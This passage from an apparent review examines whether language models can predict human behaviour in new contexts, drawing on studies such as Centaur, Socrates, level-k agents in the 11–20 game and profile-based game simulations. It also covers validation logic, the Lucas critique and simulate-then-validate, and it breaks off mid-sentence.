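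The objection about limits matters for predicting behaviour in new contexts. Nobody in the training data needs to remember 200 digits, so a model can fit the data without learning that people can't. This error shows up only when someone changes the task enough to reach the limit.

Their last objection is that successful prediction isn't explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar argument, describing Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. This is a serious problem for a theory of the mind, but a less serious one for a city that only wants a good forecast. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step. They also show how a model that only predicts can help improve a theory. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple theory did not, and used them to revise the theory until it predicted as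 well as Centaur.

Binz and Schulz (2026), two members of the Centaur team, have since gone further in the direction the critics wanted. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, they built a model called CORE from established psychological principles, such as learning from prediction errors and forgetting. It has only 452,608 weights and was not trained on ordinary text. They simulated experiments with CORE and checked for 67 effects reported in the original studies. It reproduced 50 of them.

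CORE also predicted new participants' choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. CORE had trained on other participants in all of these studies, while Centaur had trained only on the older Psych-101, so this isn't evidence that CORE transfers better. But it shows that a model can predict people very well in familiar experiments without any general knowledge of the world. CORE did worst on language and social judgement, reproducing 7 of 12 effects, and Binz and Schulz suggest that many of these tasks depend on things people learn outside the laboratory. People's responses to a new policy would probably depend on such knowledge too.

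### Fine-tuning on survey experiments

Most of Psych-101 covers learning and decision-making in the laboratory. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses data closer to policy. Its dataset, SocSci210, has 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American survey experiments on subjects such as politics and economics. The models fine-tuned on SocSci210 are called Socrates.

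The prompts contain a participant's demographic details, the text they read and the question, but none of their earlier answers. This makes the tests more like real forecasts than Centaur's were. Kolluri and colleagues held out entire studies, some of the experimental conditions within a study, or some of the questions. The table shows average Wasserstein distances for Llama 3 8B, using the best version of fine-tuning in each test. The last column uses Na and colleagues' scale, on which uniform guessing scores 0 and a fresh sample of people scores 100. Here, resampled human answers stand in for the fresh sample.

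| What was new | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Uniform guessing | Resampled human answers | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole study | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.203 | 0.125 | 64 |
| The question | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.086 | 65 |
| The condition | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 130 |

Before fine-tuning, the model did worse than uniform guessing in all three tests, so part of the improvement came from a very low starting point. A larger Socrates model, based on Qwen2.5-14B, reached a distance of 0.151 on new studies. The abstract compares this with GPT-4o's 0.174, a 13% improvement. When GPT-4o's prompt included five human answers to similar questions, its distance fell to 0.161, which reduces the fine-tuned model's advantage to about 6%.

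On new studies, the same kind of fine-tuning improved the predicted distributions of answers but lowered the larger model's accuracy for individual answers from 72.9% to 69.5%. Training the model instead to tell apart the answers of people with different demographics raised accuracy to 74.0% but improved the distributions less.

The score of 130 for new conditions, apparently the strongest result, may be the easiest to get, because the model had trained on answers to the same questions from people in the study's other conditions. If a message changes opinions only slightly, copying the answers of people who read a different message will give a very close match, perhaps even closer than the resampled answers, which contain random variation of their own. Kolluri and colleagues compare their models with uniform guessing and with untuned models, but not with this no-change prediction. They also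 score each condition separately, so, as in the climate simulations, a good match doesn't show that a model can predict which message works best.

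## Tests on newly designed games

The researchers who tested Centaur chose which unfamiliar experiments to use, and other choices might have given different results. Oh and Gobet used 18 and *Cross-Centaur* used 12, but it is hard to say what wider range of experiments either set represents. Researchers can avoid this problem by listing many possible situations in advance and drawing the test cases from the list at random.

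### Drawing situations at random

The design samples situations as well as people. The researcher defines a population of situations, such as every combination of a few game rules, and picks some at random. Before anyone plays, she finalises the predictions of the models she wants to compare. She then randomly assigns people to the chosen situations and records what they do.

In each situation *s*, the score for model 1 against model 2 is

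Λ(*s*) = the average of ln(*p*₁ / *p*₂) over the people who faced *s*,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities the two models gave to the action a person took. A positive score means that model 1 predicted better. Because every situation had a known chance of selection, the average score in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average for the whole list. Raising *e* to that average turns it back into a ratio of probabilities, so an average of 0.43 means that model 1 typically gave people's actions 1.54 times as much probability.

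With *n* situations and *m* people in each, the standard error of the average is

√((variance between situations + variance between people / *m*) / *n*).

Suppose the variance is 0.3 between situations and 0.6 between people in the same situation, and a researcher can recruit 4,500 participants. If she puts 100 people in each of 45 situations, the standard error is 0.082. If she puts three people in each of 1,500 situations, it falls to 0.018. The second design estimates the average across situations much more precisely, although it provides little information about any one situation.

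The guarantee for the lottery experiments depended on the new context being exchangeable with the old ones. Here the tested situations were drawn at random from the list, which makes them exchangeable with the rest of it.

Hullman and colleagues point out that the design also removes the need to assume no training leakage. If a model has memorised the results for 10% of the list, it will have memorised about 10% of a large random sample too, so the test still gives the right average accuracy for the list. But that average may be higher than the model's accuracy on the other 90%. A researcher who cares only about situations nobody has studied should leave the studied ones off the list.

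The confidence interval applies only to the model's average performance across the situations on the list. It doesn't extend to other situations, however similar, because they had no chance of being selected. A model with a good average can also be badly wrong about some situations on the list.

The design also requires people to act in every sampled situation. A city could test 50 posters chosen at random from 10,000 possible ones, but it could not realistically introduce 50 randomly chosen mask laws. The best examples so far therefore come from games.

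### Levels of reasoning in the 11–20 game

Manning and Horton based their test on the number-choosing game described earlier, in which models nearly always chose 19 or 20. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Each player receives the amount they request, plus 20 more if it is exactly one less than the other player's request.

Arad and Rubinstein introduced the game in 2012 to measure *level-k reasoning*, the number of steps ahead a player thinks. A level-0 player requests 20, the largest guaranteed amount. A level-1 player expects this and requests 19 to get the bonus. A level-2 player expects 19 and requests 18, and so on.

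Game theorists usually start from a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. In this game's equilibrium, players choose at random with the probabilities below, which don't match what people did.

| Request | 11–15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 students | 14% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| Equilibrium | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

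Most of the students requested 17, 18 or 19, as one would expect of people who think one to three steps ahead.

### Tuning on one game

With no special instructions, GPT-4o requested 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs. To get more varied play, Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of them describing levels of reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." They ran each prompt 100 times and calculated which mixture of prompts came closest to the students' choices. That mixture gave 47% of the weight to the prompt just quoted, 34% to one covering levels 0 to 5, and most of the rest to one for picking lower numbers at random.

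The mixture reduced the prediction error, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, from 2.7 to 0.3. This divergence is the average negative log-likelihood of people's choices minus the lowest value any prediction could achieve, so zero is a perfect match.

A good fit to the game used for tuning is weak evidence, as the dictator-game example showed, so Manning and Horton next tried two variants from the 2012 study. In the "costless" variant, anyone who requests less than 20 shekels is guaranteed 17, however low the request. The "cycle" variant also awards the bonus for requesting 20 when the other player requests 11. Without further tuning, the mixture reduced the error from 0.93 to 0.15 in the costless game and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the cycle game.

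They also tuned three sets of prompts that had no theory behind them. One set named historical figures, and the best mixture was 89% Julius Caesar and 11% Confucius. Another used Myers-Briggs personality types, and all the weight went to a single type. Neither set fitted even the original game well, with errors of 2.16 and 2.36.

The third set contained ten prompts of the form "You always pick 17", one for each number. It fitted the original game perfectly, because the tuning could copy the share of students who chose each number. These prompts produce the same choices whatever the rules are, so the set predicted no change between games. It predicted worse than untuned GPT-4o in both variants, and the level-k mixture beat it easily.

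It is less clear that the mixture won because it was based on a theory. A prompt that always gives the same number can't respond to any change, so it is easy to beat. A plain rule such as "usually pick one to three below the highest number" would be a better comparison. The results for the variants were also public, and Arad and Rubinstein had already concluded that a mix of low-level reasoners and random choosers explained all three games. Manning and Horton therefore knew level-k reasoning was a promising theory for the variants before they wrote the prompts.

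### Four new games

The next test used four games with no earlier results. Three were versions of the original game and its variants with numbers from 1 to 10, and the fourth used numbers from 1 to 7. Manning and Horton registered the prompts and the design in advance and ran the models before any people played. They then recruited 1,000 participants through the website Prolific, of whom 955 passed a check and played one game each.

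The level-k mixture's error was 53% to 73% lower than that of untuned GPT-4o, depending on the game. This result mostly holds across different measures, although on one measure the untuned model did slightly better in the costless game.

The no-change prediction is a harder test. For the three games that have a counterpart in the 2012 study, it uses the students' choices as the forecast for the new players, with every number shifted down by ten. The mixture beat this prediction in the basic and cycle games. A model tuned on one group's data can therefore sometimes predict a second group's behaviour better than the first group's behaviour in the most similar game does.

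### 1,500 games out of 883,320

For the final test, Manning and Horton varied six features of the game: the lowest and highest permitted numbers, the size of the bonus, the rule for winning it, the gap that some of those rules require between the two players' numbers, and the rule for guaranteed points. In one game, players choose a number from 5 to 14 and receive that number minus two, and both get ten extra points if their choices differ by exactly six. In others, both get the bonus if they choose the same number, or if their numbers add up to an even total. Some games reward cooperation, while others let only one player win.

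Combining these features gives 883,320 games, nearly all of them new. Manning and Horton drew 1,500 of them and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. After exclusions, they analysed 4,249 people's choices in 1,490 games, about three per game. They had built the level-k agents months earlier and didn't change them.

They compared the agents with several alternatives, including untuned GPT-4o and equilibrium play. When a game had several equilibria, they used a standard procedure to pick one. They also compared the agents with a *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which level-0 players choose at random and players at each higher level give the best response to a mix of all the levels below. They set the average level to 1.5, which had worked well in earlier research.

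A prediction that gives zero probability to something a person does gets an infinitely bad score. To prevent this, Manning and Horton mixed some random choice into every prediction except those of the cognitive hierarchy model, which already include it. Their main analysis uses 20% random choice. The table shows the probability that the level-k agents gave to people's actions divided by the probability that each alternative gave them.

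| Alternative | 5% random choice | 20% (main analysis) | 30% random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o | 1.95 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.35 | 1.48 | 1.51 |
| Equilibrium | 2.52 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| Uniform guessing | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.24 |

The agents predicted better in every comparison, and the margins are unlikely to be due to chance. For example, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.54 is about 1.48 to 1.59.

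In the main analysis, uniform guessing (the last row) predicted people's actions better than the other three baselines did, since the agents' lead over it was the smallest. It gave people's actions about 1.26 times as much probability as untuned GPT-4o did (1.54 / 1.22). Uniform guessing is therefore the hardest baseline to beat, and the agents gave people's actions 22% more probability than it did.

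The alternatives scored badly mainly because their predictions were overconfident. Before the mixing, equilibrium play assigned zero probability to more than half of the choices people made, although it was better at identifying the most likely choice.

| Prediction | People who made the choice it rated most likely |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 30.4% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 28.5% |
| Level-k agents | 24.3% |
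| Untuned GPT-4o | 16.8% |

Random guessing would have been right about 9% of the time. For a new game, the equilibrium would give a better single guess, but the agents would better predict the range of likely behaviour.

The equilibrium's disadvantage shrinks from 2.52 to 1.18 as the amount of random choice rises. Arad and Rubinstein estimated that 32% of the players in their original game chose at random, so 30% is at least as defensible as 20%. A fairer test would use earlier games to set the amount separately for each prediction.

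The comparison with untuned GPT-4o doesn't isolate the value of the theory either. The agents' prompts had them reason about the game before choosing, which the untuned model apparently didn't do. A mixture of ten prompts also tends to produce more varied choices than a single prompt, whatever the prompts contain.

Manning and Horton intended to draw evenly from the 883,320 games, but a mistake in removing duplicates underrepresented four of the 11 bonus rules. Those four rules come in four versions each, so they account for about 70% of the games, but they made up only about 40% of the draw. The confidence intervals therefore apply to a population in which those rules make up about 40% of games. The agents never did significantly worse than an alternative under any bonus rule, so reweighting the games would probably change the sizes of the ratios but not which method predicted best. The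 agents did significantly better than uniform guessing under seven of the 11 rules.

Both authors disclose a financial interest in Expected Parrot, the company behind the software that ran the simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic on economics. They registered the analysis and fixed the predictions in advance, which left less room for these interests to influence the results. This safeguard doesn't cover the cognitive hierarchy comparison, which they added later at readers' suggestion.

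### A smaller gain in sharing games

Manning and Horton tried the same approach on games about sharing money. They gave three agents numerical ratings for self-interest, fairness and concern for the total payout, and tuned the ratings on six earlier games. They then had 494 people make choices in eight new three-player games. The tuned agents' predictions of the share of people choosing each option were off by an average of 20.6 percentage points, compared with 25.9 for untuned GPT-4o.

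Agents with ratings for swimming ability, love of taxidermy and fondness for the sitcom *New Girl* did no better than the untuned model. People split fairly evenly in most of the new games, so predicting 50% every time would have been a natural baseline, but Manning and Horton don't report it.

### Finding out which descriptions help

Manning and Horton chose level-k reasoning because it suited the game. Na and colleagues instead used earlier experiments to decide which facts about people to put in the prompt. They collected 57 candidate features from research on three families of games. For each family, a language model read records of past play and rated players on the features from 0 to 10, citing evidence from the record and leaving out any feature it couldn't judge. A second model then simulated new players, with one of these profiles in the prompt for each player.

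The researchers first tested each feature alone on the earlier games and kept the one that most reliably brought the simulations closer to human results. They then kept adding features as long as each one helped in every comparison, and stopped at two features in all three families. They tested the chosen profiles, unchanged, on different people playing under different designs.

In the public-goods games, members of a group repeatedly decide how much to put into a shared pot. The learning data came from 366 games and the test data from 250 games under 40 new designs. In the bargaining games, three players trade chips that are worth different amounts to each player. The team learned from games with two or three types of chip and tested on games with four. The money-request games were Manning and Horton's own, with 596 designs for learning and 884 for testing.

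The table gives scores on the team's normalised scale, where 0 is an uninformed prediction and 100 is a second human sample.

| | Public goods | Bargaining | Money requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | Giving less after others behave badly | Proposing large, multi-chip trades | Responding to payoffs |
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best single feature only | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
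| Best two features | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| All features | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |

A single well-chosen feature improved the match considerably in all three families. The intervals are wide (37.6 to 68.1 for the public-goods score of 65.5), but the feature clearly did better than no profile in direct comparisons on the same games.

General-purpose personas, such as demographic backstories and summaries of survey answers, helped much less. These personas described people from other populations, which may explain part of the difference.

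The other features that helped in the learning stage also tended to help in the test stage, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.89 between the two rankings of features. Some features made predictions worse in both stages. One was a player's tendency to make promises in the public-goods games, although research on cooperation gives good reasons to expect promises to matter.

In the money-request games, the number of steps a player seemed to think ahead ranked only fifth of seven features. Level-k reasoning is based on this feature, so its low rank suggests that descriptions shouldn't be chosen on theoretical grounds alone. But the two studies used the feature differently. Manning and Horton wrote levels into their prompts, while Na and colleagues had a model infer them from a single choice, which often fits several levels.

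### When more information helps

Adding more features to the profiles gave no clear gain in the main tests. In bargaining, the profile with all the features was clearly worse than the best single feature, while the differences in the other two families could be due to chance. Extra features may give the simulator redundant or conflicting guidance.

In a second bargaining analysis, however, the full profile scored highest when the learning and test data contained the same mixture of two-, three- and four-chip games. It scored 81.0, compared with 67.8 for the best single feature and 52.5 for no profile. A full profile may therefore work well when the new games resemble the old ones, though a short one may be safer if the design changes.

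The benefit of a profile also depends on which model runs the simulation. The main results come from GPT-5 mini. The results below come from GPT-5.1, a larger model, with profiles newly chosen for that model.

| | No profile | Selected profile |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −9.3 | 58.6 |
| Bargaining | 91.6 | 95.2 |
| Money requests | 57.2 | 76.3 |

With the larger model, the gain from adding a profile nearly disappeared in the bargaining games and became much smaller in the money request games, because that model was already fairly good without one. In the public goods games, without a profile, the larger model did no better than the smaller one, and the gain remained.

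### The right choices in the wrong games

The score of 73.5 for money requests pools all the games that share a bonus rule, so it can hide errors in individual games. Na and colleagues therefore also scored each simulated request against what people did in the same game, and the simulations without a profile did better on this measure.

| | Average distance from human choices | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
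| No profile | 0.271 | 4.95 |
| Best single feature | 0.319 | 5.46 |
| All features | 0.320 | 5.43 |

Lower is better in both columns. The log loss calculation assigns 99% of the probability to the simulated request, so the score mostly reflects how often a person chose the same number. The figures imply that people did so roughly 31% of the time without a profile and 24% of the time with the best single feature.

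These scores have their own bias because they use only one simulated request per game. Suppose a third of people request the lowest permitted number, a third the middle one and a third the highest. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simulator that always picks the middle has an average distance of 0.33 from their choices. One that picks at random in exactly the human proportions averages 0.44, although it predicts the distribution of choices perfectly. The log loss has the same bias, and favours a simulator that always gives the most common answer.

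The profiles may therefore have made the choices more varied without making them less accurate. To test this, the researchers would need to simulate each game many times, as Manning and Horton did with 100 agents per game. Until then, the high pooled score is not evidence that the profiles help predict how people respond to a particular change in payoffs, which is usually what someone changing the payoffs wants to know.

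Even accurate individual predictions might not be enough for that purpose. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from a regression using those labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This happened because estimates can be badly off when a model's mistakes vary with the factor under study.

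### From one kind of game to another

Na and colleagues also tested using profiles from one family of games to simulate another. They instructed the simulator to treat each profile as uncertain background and not to assume that events in the earlier game had happened in the new one.

Profiles from public goods and from bargaining both improved the money-request simulations. But the best single feature from money requests lowered the public-goods score from −1.0 to −68.0, far worse than an uninformed prediction, and adding the second feature raised it only to −43.4. The bargaining feature seemed to help in public goods, but the difference could be due to chance. Profiles from the other two families had no clear effect in bargaining.

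In every family, the best profile was the one built from that family's own games. Na and colleagues suggest that record quality may explain why transfer worked better in one direction. A public-goods or bargaining record covers many decisions and often messages, whereas a money-request record is usually a single number. But the games also call for different behaviour. Someone who responds closely to payoffs in a one-off game might well keep their money in a public-goods game, so a simulator given that description could easily predict too little cooperation.

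### How far the new games were from the old

The two studies use different measures and models, so their scores can't show which method is better. Readers can still compare how much each test changed.

| Test | Learned from | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manning and Horton, four games | One 11–20 game | Range of numbers, participants | Error down 53–73% |
| Manning and Horton, 1,500 games | One 11–20 game | Most bonus rules, ranges and payoffs | 1.22 times the probability from guessing |
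| Na and colleagues, money requests | 596 related games | New combinations of familiar rules | Score up from 12.2 to 73.5 |
| Na and colleagues, public goods | 366 related games | New combinations of settings | Score up from −1.0 to 65.5 |
| Na and colleagues, bargaining | Games with two or three types of chip | A fourth type of chip | Score up from 40.5 to 77.5 |
| Na and colleagues, between families | A different kind of game | Nearly everything | Mixed, with one score falling to −68.0 |

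Both studies used the money-request games, but the test was harder for Manning and Horton's agents. Their tuning data came from a single game in which only one player can win the bonus, while many of the 1,500 games let both players win. Na and colleagues' learning data covered all 11 bonus rules, and each simulated player got a profile from a game with the same rule as the one being simulated. In the public goods games, the profiles also came from games with the same options to communicate, reward and punish. Only the bargaining test went outside the range of the learning data, and only by one type of chip.

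All of Manning and Horton's games are still closely related. In each, two strangers choose one number each, once, with the payoffs written out in front of them. A new mask rule would differ in more ways, because residents see what their neighbours do, learn whether anyone enforces the rule and decide again every day. The change from a money-request game to a public-goods game may be more comparable in that respect.

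So far, the random draw has covered only one family of games. Manning and Horton's method allows a list that mixes several families, and the confidence interval would widen to reflect how much a model's accuracy varied between them. Such a test could measure average accuracy across the families on the list, but not accuracy on other families.

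## What passing every stage allows one to conclude

A city that wants to predict how residents would respond to an untried mask law can't draw such laws at random from a list, as Manning and Horton did with games. It could instead test a model on the three stages in order and use the model's prediction if it passes them all. Passing all three is weaker evidence for that prediction than it seems, partly because of how the stages depend on one another.

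### The case for gates

The zero-shot and few-shot stages need only the December survey, while transfer needs a second survey under changed conditions. If a model can't predict 600 residents from the answers of 300 others, the city can save the cost of the second survey. Chen and colleagues also want evidence of "basic learnability" before they test transfer. Without it, a good August prediction could easily be luck, and a bad one would be hard to attribute to the change of context.

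The cost argument applies only if the second survey has not yet been run. Both Beijing surveys were already about three years old or more when OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o used in the study. The researchers could have tested all eleven precautions at every stage with some extra model runs, so the gates saved little and discarded some useful results.

### Whether a model needs one pass before the next

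Suppose that 70% of residents wear masks in December and 94% in August, after masks become compulsory. Two models predict the following rates.

| | December, no examples | December, with examples | August, with December examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rate | 70% | 70% | 94% |
| Model A | 50% | 70% | 95% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Model A predicts the effect of a compulsory mask rule well, but without examples it can't predict how common masks are in this city. It therefore fails the zero-shot stage and passes the few-shot and transfer stages. Model B passes the zero-shot and few-shot stages but fails the transfer stage, where it repeats the rate from before the rule. If the city dropped every model that failed the zero-shot stage, it would keep Model B, which can't predict the rule's effect.

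Similarly, untuned GPT-4o predicted students' choices in the 11–20 game badly, but it predicted new games much better once Manning and Horton had used those choices to select its prompts. If they had required the model to pass a zero-shot test first, their project would have ended at the start. Chen and colleagues sensibly have no such requirement, and two of their precautions failed without examples but passed with them.

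The same game also provides a case like Model B. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o on the original players' choices and reasons, after which a statistical test could no longer distinguish its choices from theirs. The researchers warned that this gave no indication of how the model would do in new situations. One of them, Lee, later reported in *Can AI Stand in for Your Consumers?* (2026) that the model failed on a simple variation of the game, but gave no figures.

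Both teams started from GPT-4o and data from the same experiment, but only one of the resulting predictors is known to have transferred. A pass therefore applies to a model together with its prompts and reference data, so a researcher who changes any of these has to test again.

Requiring a prediction to pass the few-shot stage is easier to justify, but it can also reject a usable forecast. In Beijing, the prediction for regularly disinfecting the home passed the zero-shot stage but failed once examples were added. The examples may have made the prediction worse, in which case the zero-shot prompt might still have predicted behaviour in August well.

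### Counting only the survivors

Gates also change what a pass rate means. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 2,000 behaviours, and only those that pass one stage go on to the next. Half are easy to predict, with a 90% chance of passing any stage, and half are hard, with a 30% chance.

| Stage | Behaviours tested | Easy ones that pass | Hard ones that pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 900 | 300 | 60% |
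| 2 | 1,200 | 810 | 90 | 75% |
| 3 | 900 | 729 | 27 | 84% |

The pass rate climbs from 60% to 84% because the behaviours that are hard to predict drop out, not because the model learns or the stages get easier. Only 756 of the original 2,000 behaviours, or 38%, pass all three stages.

The 78% pass rate for static transfer in Beijing likewise covers only the nine behaviours that remained of the original eleven, seven of which passed. Both kinds of mask wearing failed at that stage, so pass rates from any later test that left them out are little evidence of how well the model predicts mask wearing. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing every behaviour at every stage they have data for, and using the gates only to decide which forecasts to rely on.

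### How much evidence three passes provide

A pass is evidence that a model generalises only if a model that doesn't generalise would be less likely to pass. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a pass if the model generalises, divided by the probability of a pass if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds that the model generalises before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose a model that generalises passes each stage with probability 0.95, and one that doesn't passes with probability 0.5. If the stages are independent, the ratio for three passes is

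(0.95 / 0.5)³ ≈ 6.9.

A researcher who had thought the model had a 20% chance of generalising should now put it at 63%.

But a model that can't generalise might pass all three stages for a single reason, such as having read about the whole episode in its training text. If there is a 50% chance that it has, and it then passes everything, the ratio is only

0.95³ / 0.5 ≈ 1.7.

The same researcher should now raise their estimate from 20% to only 30%. The second and third passes add almost no evidence, because a model that had memorised the relevant material would pass them anyway.

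The passes in Beijing may have several shared causes. GPT-4o's training text covers the period of both surveys, the same lenient pass mark applied throughout, and many precautions changed little. For the same reasons, the seven precautions that passed are not seven independent pieces of evidence.

One hard test can provide stronger evidence than three easy ones. Suppose a model that generalises passes a transfer test 95% of the time. If a model that can't generalise passes only 10% of the time, a single pass gives a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in favour of generalisation. If the pass mark is so lenient that copying the old answers succeeds 90% of the time, the ratio is 1.06, and a pass is almost no evidence. These probabilities are invented, but a researcher can roughly estimate the real pass rate for models that can't generalise by running simple rules, such as predicting no change, through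 the same stages and counting how often they pass.

### From tested contexts to untested ones

After their tests, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate 120 hypothetical epidemics. They combined six levels of contagiousness (each infected person infects between 0.8 and 10 others on average), five fatality rates from 0.1% to 5%, and four levels of community control. The human data cover two points in one epidemic and three levels of control. Thirty of the 120 scenarios have no community controls, a condition that none of the survey answers describe.

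The simulations tracked one precaution, disinfecting drain seals. In the most contagious and deadly scenario, its score was highest without controls, at 3.43 out of 5. Chen and colleagues suggest that residents without official protection would panic and take more precautions themselves. They conclude that governments should match the strictness of controls to the risk.

They also estimate that if the drain score rose from 2.62 in one scenario to 3.83 in another, Beijing would discharge over 244,518 more tons of disinfectant into its wastewater each year. That figure is misleadingly precise, because it depends on a predicted difference of 1.21 points between two scenarios without human data. With 120 residents, an average could be a full point off and still pass the earlier tests.

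The advice about controls also depends on differences between control levels, which the tests didn't score.

The forecast for December 2022, when China dropped most of its controls, also goes well beyond the tested contexts. Its fatality rate of 0.05% is lower than in any of the 120 scenarios. Unlike most of those scenarios, this one happened, so if anyone collected residents' answers at the time, comparing them with the forecast would be another transfer test.

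Applying the earlier passes to any of these cases means assuming that whatever made the August predictions accurate still operates there. Manning and Horton call the step to a new environment "an unavoidable inductive leap" and recommend making it explicit. With a prompt such as "you are self-interested but fair", a reader can see what is supposed to stay the same and judge whether it will. The assumption is harder to identify when a model has only been given 300 past answers.

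### Small errors that distort an effect

Hullman and colleagues argue that, even without training leakage, a model that matches human behaviour well in some cases may still give biased results in others, because its errors may be related to what the researcher wants to study.

Suppose 60% of residents wear masks without a rule and 70% with one, so the rule's effect is 10 points. A model predicts 63% and 67%. Each prediction is only 3 points off, and the errors cancel out on average, but the predicted effect is 4 points, less than half the real one. In general, if *Z* is the presence of the rule and *e* is the model's error, a simple regression gets the effect wrong by

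Cov(*Z*, *e*) / Var(*Z*).

The bias is zero only if the errors are unrelated to the rule, however small they are.

Simulating more residents doesn't correct the error. With 200 simulated residents in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is about 4 ± 9 points, which includes the true value of 10. With 100,000 in each group, it is about 4 ± 0.4, so the city would be very confident in the wrong answer.

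The bias can be large even when most predictions are right. Hullman and colleagues report that it was roughly 30% in a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which 90% of the labels were accurate.

This argument rules out a guarantee, but a model may still estimate effects well. If it has accurately predicted the effects of 30 earlier rules, that is a good reason to give weight to its prediction for a similar rule.

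### When a policy changes how people decide

Economists have argued about a closely related problem since the 1970s. Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* criticised fitting equations to past economic data and then using them to simulate new policies. The numbers in those equations summarise how people make decisions, and people take policy into account when they decide, so a new policy can change the numbers.

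One of his examples is household spending. Suppose people spend a fixed share *k* of their permanent income, the steady income they expect over the long run, and don't adjust their spending to temporary ups and downs. The spending that goes with each extra dollar of income in past data is then

*k* × Var(permanent) / (Var(permanent) + Var(temporary)).

If *k* is 0.9 and the two kinds of income vary equally, people in the data spend 45 cents of each extra dollar. Suppose the government then announces a permanent payment of $100 a month. Once people believe it will last, they spend $90 of it. If it were a single payment, they would spend hardly any. The 45-cent figure was correct for the past but is wrong for both policies, and more data from before the announcement would only make that estimate more precise.

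Masks could work the same way. While masks are voluntary, worry may be a good predictor of who wears one. Under a compulsory rule, people also think about fines and inspectors, so worry matters less.

Lucas accepted that the equations made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept adjusting them to correct recent errors, which made them accurate from one quarter to the next but provided no evidence about untried policies. Similarly, if a city adds each month's survey answers to a model's prompt, the model's forecasts for the following month may be excellent, but they wouldn't test whether it can predict what happens under a new law.

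Manning and Horton reply that language models are "less susceptible to the Lucas critique", if they are susceptible at all. An equation has a fixed form, while a language model can read a description of the new policy, reason about its implications and respond differently. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) makes a similar point. An equation fitted to how people divide money between two players can't be used for three players or account for the players being friends, but a researcher can add these facts to a prompt.

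The same paper simulates a minimum wage by having 43 language models act as employers and choose between two dishwashers, one with a year's experience and one with none. A minimum wage of $15 an hour made the models more likely to hire the experienced worker, in line with a real experiment in which employers shifted towards more productive workers. Nobody had fitted the models to hiring data under a minimum wage.

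However, a model could produce this result with little insight into employers. The rule often raised both candidates' pay to the same level, and anyone who prefers experience at equal pay would then choose the more experienced candidate. The size of the shift was also unstable, more than tripling from 0.08 to 0.27 years of experience when the prompt mentioned that the typical wage was $12.

The reply therefore convincingly answers one part of the critique. A language model isn't limited to the old decision rule, and the 1,500 new games are evidence that its predictions can adapt usefully when the rules change. But a model can respond to a new policy differently from how people would, and its success under the old policy doesn't rule this out.

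Tuning can also bring back the original problem. Manning and Horton set the mix of shallow and deep thinkers using one game. If a larger bonus leads people to think harder, that mix will change, like the numbers in an economist's equation. Their games also involved only one choice, so they couldn't test how people's expectations change as they learn how a policy works in practice.

### The sceptical case about extrapolation

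Some critics doubt that testing can justify predictions about new contexts at all. Stafford's *Predicting human behaviour* reports one such argument, from a talk by Lee. Suppose a model has learned what people did in situations 1, 2 and 3. It may be able to recall those results and interpolate between them, but neither ability shows that it can predict what people will do in situation 4, which lies outside that range. If situation 4 is truly new, there are no data on it, so nobody can validate the prediction in advance.

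Lee goes further in the slides, arguing that even if a model correctly predicts a person's behaviour on one task, we can't infer that it will do so on a slightly different task, because there is no accepted measure of how different two tasks are.

The evidence comes largely from Gao and colleagues, who ran eight models 1,000 times each on the 11–20 game. None matched the human distribution. When the researchers changed the rules, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus kept giving the same answers, even in the variant where people chose 19 more often. Translating the prompt into another language changed some models' answers, which shouldn't happen because the rules were the same. These models date from early 2024 or before, so the results don't show how often current ones make the same mistakes.

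The argument is right that a prediction about a new situation comes without a guarantee, but wrong if it implies that there can be no evidence for one. Researchers can test a model on a known context whose results they have withheld from it, and a model that keeps passing such tests deserves some trust. People came to trust Newtonian mechanics, Stafford's example of a theory that does extrapolate, partly because it passed tests like these.

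The more serious difficulty is the lack of a measure of how far a new case is from those already tested. Newton's laws specify which facts matter, such as mass and force, so a physicist can tell whether a new case falls under them. There is no comparable list for a language model's predictions about people. After 40 successful transfers, the city may have no good way to tell whether the next law resembles the first 40.

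Stafford thinks the remedy is a causal account of human behaviour, and that the problem affects all of behavioural science. A regression or a panel of experts would also have to extrapolate, so a model could be too unreliable for the city to trust by itself and still be the best forecaster available.

### Using simulations to choose human studies

The city can avoid relying on the model's predictions by using them only to decide what to test on people. Hullman and colleagues call this *simulate-then-validate*. The researcher simulates many possible studies, runs the most promising ones with human participants, and draws conclusions from the participants' answers.

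How much this helps depends on the model's false positives. Suppose the city has 100 draft posters, of which 10 would increase mask wearing.

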